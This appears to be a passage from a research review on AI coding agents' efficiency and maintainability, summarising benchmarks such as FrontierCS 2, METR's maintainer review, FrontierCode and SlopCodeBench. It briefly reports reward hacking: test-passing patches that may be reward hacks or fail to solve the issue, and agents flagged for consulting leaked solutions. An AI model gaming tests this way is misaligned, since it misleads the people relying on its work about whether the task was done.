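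On the median task, the patches from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were as fast as the expert's. Their harmonic means are low because of a small number of tasks, typically ones where the expert achieved an enormous speedup and the agent missed it or broke a test. These failures usually leave the code about as slow as before and seldom make it slower. They matter more to a team that wants to find every large speedup than to one that wants a typical slow function improved, for which the median is more relevant.

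The audit also pooled ten submissions, each pairing OpenHands with a different model. At least one submission matched or beat the reference on 384 (85.3%) of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had survived the reruns, and at least one made the code faster than the original on 449. On the other 66 tasks, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the developer's speedup. In about half of these, it used the same general strategy as the developer but did not take it far enough.

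The 85.3% figure is an estimate of what a team could get by running ten different agents and keeping the fastest correct patch; no single agent achieved it. Selecting patches this way is practical for speed because a computer can do the comparison. Some of the selected patches may be reward hacks, since passing the tests does not rule this out.

These benchmarks leave out part of an engineer's job. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually have to find the slow operation from measurements of a running system, whereas the agents received a script that reproduced the problem. *SWE-Opt* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks of whole projects mostly measured only running time, so a patch could gain speed by using far more memory without lowering its score.

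### Competing with published research code

A developer's patch may leave plenty of room for further improvement. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (October 2026) set a harder target in *FrontierCS 2*. They took code that researchers had released with their papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write a better replacement. The 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, including databases, machine learning and cryptography.

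An agent has five hours and can submit any number of patches, each scored on a set of practice workloads. It then chooses one final patch, which the evaluators also run on workloads the agent has never seen. To pass, the patch must beat the authors' deleted code on every measure and every workload. In one video-generation task, the patch had to run in at most 96% of the original's time while keeping image quality within narrow limits. An agent that reproduced the published method exactly from memory would therefore fail.

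Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were passed by none of the agents. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the standard error of the top score is about seven percentage points. Some tasks measure something other than efficiency, such as how well a defence blocks attacks. The pass rate understates how often agents beat the authors' code overall, because most runs that beat it on the combined score still fell short on at least one measure or workload.

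Most agents made the video generator faster than the original on every clip, but all of them failed the task on image quality. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with two clips outside the limits. On another task, agents had to improve a method that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one it is. Each reply carried many values that the client rarely needs, and Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, a technique from disk storage. No other passing run shrank the messages nearly as much.

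Ten months earlier, *FrontierCS* (2025) had reported that models were far behind human experts and often produced code that merely worked. The models improved in the meantime, but part of the improvement may come from feedback. In the first version, a model received a problem statement and submitted one program with no feedback, while agents in the second version started from a working project and could measure their progress.

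When someone asks for speed and the agent can measure it, the best agents now often match or beat the code of human specialists, although a single attempt can still miss a large speedup or damage something else. The claim that models are weak on efficiency was reasonable in 2024 and early 2025, but it is now wrong as a general statement about ability. The evidence about what models do when nobody asks for speed is much older, and comes mainly from models that wrote one short function without running it. A current agent told to expect a million customer records would almost certainly avoid comparing every pair. The newer benchmarks do not test whether it would do so when nobody mentions the number of records, because they all ask for better performance.

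An optimisation can make code faster but worse in ways that a timed test does not measure. One FrontierCS 2 task involved a hardware circuit that decides which network packet to send next. Claude Opus 5.5's design was the fastest and got the highest score, but the score did not include circuit size. On the largest test, the design used the most circuitry of the three that passed, and it did not support priority queues as large as those the original was meant to handle. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary Python projects, where agents often sped up code by sharing caches across a whole module or replacing library functions while the program ran. The experts' changes affected less of the surrounding code and were easier to maintain.

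## Maintainability of a single change

No instrument directly measures how easy a program is to change. Researchers who want to judge code without waiting to see how hard it is to change later can either run a static analysis tool that counts features associated with poor maintainability or ask experienced developers whether they would accept the code. The two methods have given opposite results. Tools mostly rate short generated programs as good as human ones or better, while maintainers of real projects would reject roughly half of the generated patches that pass the tests.

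### What static analysis tools count

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. If the function is drawn as a flow chart with one start, one end, *N* boxes and *E* arrows, its complexity is *E* − *N* + 2. This usually equals the number of branch points, such as loops and conditions, plus one. In the customer-records function, the part that looks for repeats has two loops and one condition, so its complexity is 4. A version that checks addresses against a set needs one loop and one condition, so its complexity is 3. Each extra path is another case to understand and test. McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10.

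The helper `clean_email` has no branches, so it gets the best possible score of 1. But it is the part of the program a maintainer is most likely to object to, because it duplicates `normalize_email`.

SonarQube, a tool from the company Sonar, checks code against a list of rules and reports every violation. It sorts these issues into bugs (errors that can cause failures or unexpected behaviour), vulnerabilities (security risks) and code smells. Each issue also has one of four severities. Blocker issues, such as a connection the program never closes, need fixing at once, and critical issues are nearly as urgent. Duplicated blocks of code are major issues, and style issues are minor.

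SonarQube also estimates how many minutes each issue would take to fix. The estimate comes from a formula, not from timing developers, so it is the same regardless of how well the developer knows the code.

### Generated Python and contest solutions

In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used SonarQube to compare human and LLM-generated solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python exercises from sites such as Codeforces. The exercises are at introductory, interview and competition levels.

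The August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved problems under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only the problem and a one-line request for a Python solution, with no mention of quality. The few-shot prompt added sample human solutions. For the fine-tuned condition, the researchers trained the model further on 240 problems with their answers.

Santa Molison and colleagues report how the issues at each severity level were divided among the four groups of programs. The shares below come from adding their figures across severity levels, and the repair times are averages.

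| Level | Measure | Human | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Share of bugs | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Introductory | Share of code smells | 22% | 51% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Introductory | Minutes to fix an issue | 7.20 | 3.75 | 4.72 | 5.00 |
| Interview | Share of bugs | 83% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Interview | Share of code smells | 28% | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Interview | Minutes to fix an issue | 7.06 | 5.48 | 6.13 | 4.67 |
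| Competition | Share of bugs | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Competition | Share of code smells | 40% | 32% | 27% | 1% |
| Competition | Minutes to fix an issue | 6.95 | 6.14 | 7.33 | 7.60 |

Human solutions account for most of the bugs at every difficulty level, and their issues take the longest to fix at the two easier levels. The paper concludes that generated code has fewer bugs and takes less effort to fix overall.

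The results for code smells, the measure closest to maintainability, are less favourable. On introductory problems, the odds of a smell were 3.57 times higher for zero-shot code than for human code, and the difference was not statistically significant at the other two levels. Minor smells in zero-shot code made up about a third of all smells at the introductory level. These partly explain the shorter repair times, because a program with many trivial issues has a low average repair time per issue even if it needs more work in total.

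Each group's share of the issues also depends on how many programs it contained. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on only 480 problems, which may partly explain its tiny share.

Code can pass its test cases and still contain what SonarQube counts as bugs. When the researchers ran 15 sampled solutions from each group, all 15 human solutions passed, although human code accounted for most of the bugs. Eight of the zero-shot solutions passed, as did 13 of the few-shot and seven of the fine-tuned. The few-shot result overstates the model's ability, because the prompt included human solutions to the same problem. The fine-tuned model had by far the cleanest code but the most failures. Code that does not work can satisfy every style rule, so a fair comparison of maintainability would include only working programs.

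*Analyzing LLM-Generated Code According to Four ISO/IEC 5055:2021 Categories* (2025) reached a similar verdict with a broader set of models. Nine models each wrote Python for nine algorithms from high-performance computing, machine learning and data processing, using short, medium and long prompts. ISO/IEC 5055, a companion to the quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, measures maintainability, reliability, performance efficiency and security from source code alone. The researchers ran four static analysis tools and combined the results into one score per category. Gemini's code scored best for maintainability and GPT-4-Turbo's for the other three. They concluded that models with suitable prompts and settings can write code that matches or exceeds human code in all four categories.

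All the human code in that comparison was nine algorithms by a single developer, which is weak evidence about human code in general. Comparing that developer with the best of nine models also favors the models, because it gives them nine chances to win. Static analysis is also an odd way to judge performance efficiency, since many of the worst mistakes in the timed benchmarks, such as working on the wrong function, show up only when someone runs the code.

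### Why short problems favour the models

People who solve contest problems have no reason to tidy their code, because an automatic judge checks the answer and the running time, and nobody will maintain the program. One human solution in the SonarQube study imported everything from a standard Python module but used none of it, which SonarQube rated a critical issue. Santa Molison and colleagues accept that the people who wrote these solutions may have given quality a low priority or ignored it. They also cite a study by Dantas and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's Java snippets were cleaner and more consistently named than recommendations from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The Stack Overflow snippets were also mostly written to illustrate an answer. A model that writes better code than these samples may still write worse code than a professional working on a product.

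A self-contained problem also removes most opportunities to write unmaintainable code, because there are no existing functions to duplicate, project conventions to break or unrelated files to disturb. `clean_email` would be a sensible answer to a standalone exercise, and a tool that scans only the new file cannot detect when it duplicates an existing function.

Evaluating code in real projects does not fully solve this problem, because the tools still measure the same things. When Atlassian compared its own agent's code with human code in real projects, it also found small differences. Rules and complexity counts capture little of what a reviewer considers, such as whether a change is in the right place.

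### Maintainers' verdicts on working patches

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, asked reviewers that question directly in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches, and found that they had done so in only one of 27 tasks.

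The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being acceptable. METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which both favoured the models, but the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks.

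Reviewers are inconsistent, so a raw acceptance rate is hard to interpret. To measure how strict these reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of their objections to human work were small.

METR treats this 68% as a perfect score and divides every model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 70% of tasks, the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 36 percentage points before the adjustment and 20 after.

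Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches. Its standard error is about seven points, which METR's error margins leave out. If the true rate were 55%, the 34% in the example would become 62%, and if it were 81%, it would become 42%. The method also assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject sound patches equally often whether a model or a person wrote them. Some reviewers may have recognised human patches that were part of their project, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. But the gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23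 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since only one person reviewed the pytest patches, the larger gap there could come from the project or from the reviewer.

Maintainability accounts for only part of the gap. METR's reviewers could reject a patch because it failed to resolve the issue, broke other code or was of poor quality, which included wordy code and code that ignored the project's standards. The first two reasons are correctness errors that the tests missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more cases where its patches passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic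 models.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and eight minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the gap is large but much less sure whether it is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had led the field on release.

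METR's main caveat is that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise and resubmit a patch when reviewers object. METR therefore does not claim that the models lacked the ability to satisfy maintainers, and thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Its experiment measured what agents do by default on small fixes, whose human versions averaged about 17 changed lines. The newest model tested dates from late 2025. The result is good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstated how much finished work those agents could deliver, but a poor basis for judging the agents of late 2026.

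### Maintainers' objections as automatic checks

Repeating METR's study for every new model would mean paying maintainers each time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers instead write down their standards once, in a form that a computer can apply to any patch. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers prepared the first version, released on June 8, 2026, and spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks.

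In FrontierCode, the agent gets a short description of the change and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would. FrontierCode tests something between ability and default behaviour, because the agent is told to follow good practice in general, but the prompt leaves out most of the design choices that the maintainer will judge.

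The grading combines six kinds of check.

| Check | Method | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run the maintainer's tests on the patched project | All tests pass |
| Adapted tests | A language model adjusts the tests to the names and structure the agent chose, then the computer runs them | The adjusted tests pass |
| Build and style commands | Run the project's own tools | No errors |
| Reverse-classical | Run the agent's new tests on the old, unfixed code | The tests fail |
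| Scope | Compare the changed files and lines with limits the maintainer set | The patch stays within them |
| Model review | A language model grades the patch against a written instruction | The grade reaches a threshold |

Adapted tests address the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a correct patch could fail for not using the name `get_annotation`.

The reverse-classical check is a simple way to judge tests that the agent wrote. It rejects any test that passes on the old code. Suppose an agent fixes a function that fails to merge addresses differing only in capitalization. If its new test contains only lower-case addresses, the test passes on both the broken and the repaired code and would not catch a return of the bug, so the check rejects it. The check is weaker when the task is to add a new function. Any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the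 function does not exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful.

Scope checks are meant to catch unnecessary changes, which take reviewers time to read and may conflict with a colleague's work. A maintainer can list files that the agent must leave alone or delete, limit the number of lines a patch may add, and have a language model check that a change stays inside a particular function. A fixed limit can reject a sound solution that needs more lines, so the benchmark's builders had each task's author write a valid alternative solution and check whether the grading wrongly rejected it.

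The maintainer also marks every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults that would stop a merge, which can include slow code or an overlarge change as well as wrong results. Non-blockers are matters such as readability that a reviewer might mention but let pass. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so a patch that misses only non-blockers with a fifth of the total weight scores 80%.

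### A warning split between two streams

Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference between correct and acceptable code with a task from `jsonschema`, a C++ project. The program prints warnings from many places, and the maintainer wants them all to go through a new helper, `LOG_WARNING()`. The helper must add the prefix "warning:" and write to standard error whether or not the user has asked for detailed messages.

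The difficulty lies in warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer expects the whole message to pass through the helper, as in this simplified example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other schemas may stop loading.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and wrote the others straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

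```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other schemas may stop loading.\n";
```

Both versions print identical text, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them. But the second version works only while the helper writes to standard error. If a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. To prevent this, the maintainer would have to find and fix every such message by hand, which the helper was supposed to make unnecessary.

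The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so Opus 4.8's otherwise working patch scored zero. The grade is strict, since a reviewer could describe the mistake in one sentence and the model could probably correct it in a minute. In METR's terms, the patch was most of the way to being acceptable. The grade also depends on the maintainer's prediction that somebody will change the helper one day. Testing such predictions takes more than a review of one finished patch, but experiments in which agents extend earlier code can do it.

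### Scores from June to October 2026

The first version of FrontierCode has three sets of tasks: Extended (all 150), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three in June, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 3.8% on Diamond but 37% on Extended, so its gap to Claude Opus 4.8 was proportionally larger on the hardest tasks.

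The tasks come from public projects, so an agent with internet access may find the change that a human developer made. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version 1.1 distinguishes this from legitimate internet use and gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) has larger tasks than version 1.1, including security fixes and speed improvements, and draws them from 55% more projects. On average, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and there are 43% more blockers.

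| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Scores are lower on version 2.0 because the test became harder. The new tasks also separate the models much more clearly. The gap between the highest and lowest of these eight scores was 10.7 points on version 1.1 and 27.8 points on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on the new version, while Kimi K3 scored more than 26 points lower.

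One reason may be the greater emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. These criteria cover unstated correctness requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same bug. An agent that repairs only the part in the request has followed the instruction, but a maintainer would have to ask for a second patch. Cognition complains that other benchmarks spell out every requirement, and so test whether a model can follow a long specification rather than whether it can work without one.

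Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is a lower bound on the share of its patches that clear all the blockers. The actual share is probably higher, because patches that clear them can still lose marks on the other criteria, so the score is not the share that maintainers would merge. In version 1.0, Cognition ran each model five times at every available reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem, and reported the best setting. Version 2.0 also shows each model at its best setting, which slightly favors models that offer many settings.

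It is also unclear how well a person would do on FrontierCode. The reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says that its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, so much of the human work that maintainers accepted might lose marks on this benchmark. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of merged human patches. A similar baseline for FrontierCode would help show how much of the gap between 45.5% and 100% separates models from good human contributors.

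### Who sets the standard

Cognition benefits commercially if buyers believe tests alone cannot show which agent is good, so its benchmark needs more scrutiny than one from a neutral body. However, the tasks are private. This makes it harder for solutions to leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a blocker is reasonable or a scope limit too tight. The published `LOG_WARNING()` task helps because readers can judge the maintainer's decision for themselves.

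The models also ran inside different agent programs. For version 1.1, Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among them, so each score reflects both the model and the program. A difference of two or three points, such as the one between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could come from either.

A language model judges some of the criteria, including most of those about readability and design. It may overlook faults that it shares with the models it grades, or mark down a good solution that looks unfamiliar. To guard against such errors, Lu and colleagues had each task's writer try to earn marks with a deliberately bad solution, and write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores ranked them correctly. They report 81% fewer misclassified patches than in other leading benchmarks, based on their own analysis of agents' runs. They do not report how often the grading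 model agrees with a maintainer about quality.

FrontierCode's single score also does not distinguish wrong results from poor design. *Senior SWE-Bench*, from the AI data company Snorkel, separates them by reporting a basic solve rate and a tasteful solve rate, which adds criteria about design preferences and a judge's assessment of the code's taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives the July results.

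| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

Of the four models, GPT-5.5 produced the most working solutions but the fewest tasteful ones, so a team choosing by tests alone would have picked the model whose code most often needed redesigning. More than two-thirds of its basic solutions failed when design was also judged, compared with just over a third for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. METR's human maintainers had found the same weakness in GPT-5, a generation earlier, on different tasks, which makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of Snorkel's judge.

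## Maintainability when code is extended

Other experiments test maintainability directly by requiring further changes to the code. In some, an agent repeatedly extends a program it wrote. In others, a new developer or a fresh agent changes existing code, and the researchers measure the time or money this takes.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent builds a program from the first specification, then gets a new specification at each later checkpoint and extends its own code to meet it. It keeps its files but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out the design by reading the code.

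One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints, while one that keeps this logic in a separate part only has to add the new languages there. The specifications describe only what the program accepts and prints, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

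A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for it and for every earlier checkpoint. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or illustrates, at 66.8% of checkpoints. Much of the gap between the two rates comes from the strict rule, because an edge case that an agent misses early can make it fail every later checkpoint.

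### How to measure erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of code structure that do not depend on the tests. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complex. Each function *f* has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines of source code, SLOC:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

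Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 16 | 25 | 16 × 5 = 80 |
| `load` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `save` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only `main` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 80/120, or 0.67. If a developer splits `main` into two functions with complexities of 9 and 8, erosion drops to zero, although the program still makes the same decisions. In a small program, one function that crosses the threshold can therefore greatly change the score.

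*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A tool checks the code against a list of wasteful patterns, and another check finds blocks with the same structure as code elsewhere in the program. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern and 40 are duplicates, with 10 lines counted in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200, or 0.40. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists the patterns. One is a loop over `range(len(...))`, which appears in the customer-records function.

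### How the code changed over successive checkpoints

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to the forge problem, a command-line tool for managing resources, is an extreme example. At the first checkpoint, its `main` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library for parsing options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had grown from about 80 to about 1,400. The agent had dropped the library and written two branches for each of seven options, one for each way of writing the option, such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`.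 The pairs differ only in the option's name, but the agent never moved the shared logic into a helper, so adding an eighth option in the same style means copying the pair again.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. The human code averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' code. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects and 77% of the agents' runs.

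The comparison favors human code, because all the human projects were still being maintained, and projects whose code becomes unworkable are less likely to survive. The list of wasteful patterns also draws partly on examples of verbose code from agents and on complaints on social media, so it probably detects agents' bad habits better than human ones. Orlanski and colleagues also report that agents' code eroded about five times as fast as human code, but this difference in speed is less reliable than the difference in levels, because it compares one checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, with the interval between two randomly chosen commits.

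The agents' pass rate on core tests also fell as the programs grew, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. However, later checkpoints may simply be harder. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with its cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). The benchmark therefore shows that agents' code becomes untidy as they extend it, but does not show that the untidiness causes their failures.

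### Scores in November 2026

The models in the paper are several generations old, but the leaderboard includes newer ones. Each model runs at a chosen level of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
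| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Average human repository | n/a | 0.34 | 0.19 | n/a |

GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Its code is much less verbose, and its highest-effort run is the only entry below the human average for verbosity. However, erosion is well above the human figure in all the model runs in the table, and it is worse in Astra's runs than in GPT-5.5's. More effort gave both Astra and Opus 5.5 a tidier structure, but for Opus 5.5 it quadrupled the cost and did not raise the score.

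Small differences in verbosity should be interpreted with some caution. In every row of the leaderboard, the value in the column for the share of lines that match wasteful patterns is larger than the verbosity score. This is impossible under the published formula, so the column presumably measures something else.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt in these experiments tells the agent to meet the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do," so the scores describe what agents do when nobody asks for quality. To test whether asking helps, Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. The anti-slop prompt lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, long chains of conditions and variables used only once. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan before writing any code and to tidy up at the end.

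| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Orlanski and colleagues report in their abstract a reduction of up to a third at the start of a problem. This matches their detailed results for verbosity, but those for erosion show a larger reduction of up to 62%. Under the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human repository, so the high erosion under the standard prompt reflects default behaviour more than a limit on ability. Some of the improvement is expected, though, because the prompt names several of the patterns that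 the two measures penalise.

The prompts did not change the rate of decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. A better start still helps, although the rate of decline matters more for a project that lasts years. Erosion in agents' code typically rises by about 2.6 points per checkpoint, so the 28-point gap between GPT-5.5's two averages equals more than ten checkpoints of decline, and the longest problem has eight.

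Both prompts also made checkpoints 12.1% more expensive on average, and the anti-slop prompt lowered the share of solved checkpoints by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.5, which solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29. With one run per prompt, some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Sequences of changes in real projects

SlopCodeBench problems start from an empty folder, whereas most developers work on projects that already exist. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEP, a benchmark built from the histories of six Python projects. Its 168 tasks contain 963 pull requests in their original order. In one setting, the agent receives the requests one after another, as in a conversation with a developer. In the other, it gets all the requirements at the start.

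SWE-bench tasks are independent, so a mistake in one patch never affects the next, whereas on SWE-STEP the agent has to build on its own earlier code. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* reports that tests on isolated tasks can overstate an agent's success rate by up to 20 percentage points. That gap includes plain bugs that the agent carried forward as well as code that was correct but hard to change. Even when the agents' code passed the tests, it accumulated more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) than the human developers' code. It also had higher cognitive complexity, a measure that penalises nested and interrupted logic.

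*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much larger steps. Each of its 69 tasks has five to 15 steps, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. One step, for example, is to move a Lua interpreter from version 5.3 of the language to version 5.4. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts at a task. Across all nine models, steps passed 70.2% of the time after a successful step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one.

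Faulty code from earlier steps would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty, because a task that is hard at one step is probably hard at the next. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these explanations by starting agents from a correct solution to the earlier steps. One run shows how inherited code can mislead an agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program gave an undefined value where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

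### Developers who inherit code written with AI

In these benchmarks, the agent maintains its own code, but in most companies a colleague may have to do it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that works in a controlled trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers published their plan in advance. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI. If AI assistance makes code harder to maintain, the participants who inherited code written with AI should have taken longer or produced worse results.

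Borg and colleagues found that whether the original code was written with AI made no significant difference to how long developers took to extend it or to the quality of the result. They measured quality with CodeHealth, CodeScene's score from 1 to 10, which drops with each code smell. A Bayesian analysis, which estimates how large an effect could plausibly be, suggested that any benefit from AI was at most small and very uncertain. There was a slight sign of better CodeHealth when the original author used AI habitually. In the first phase, when the original code was written, developers with an assistant finished 30.7% faster at the median.

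The trial by Borg and colleagues is the best-controlled evidence about the effect on later developers, and it contradicts the more alarming predictions. But it dates from late 2024, when people typically used assistants to complete lines or answer questions and designed the software themselves. It also covers only one round of extension on one application. Its results are compatible with those of SlopCodeBench, because the agents there wrote all the code themselves and extended it up to seven times. Borg and colleagues mention two risks that their trial did not address: assistants may generate too much code, and developers may stop understanding the code they own.

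### Whether untidy code matters if agents maintain it

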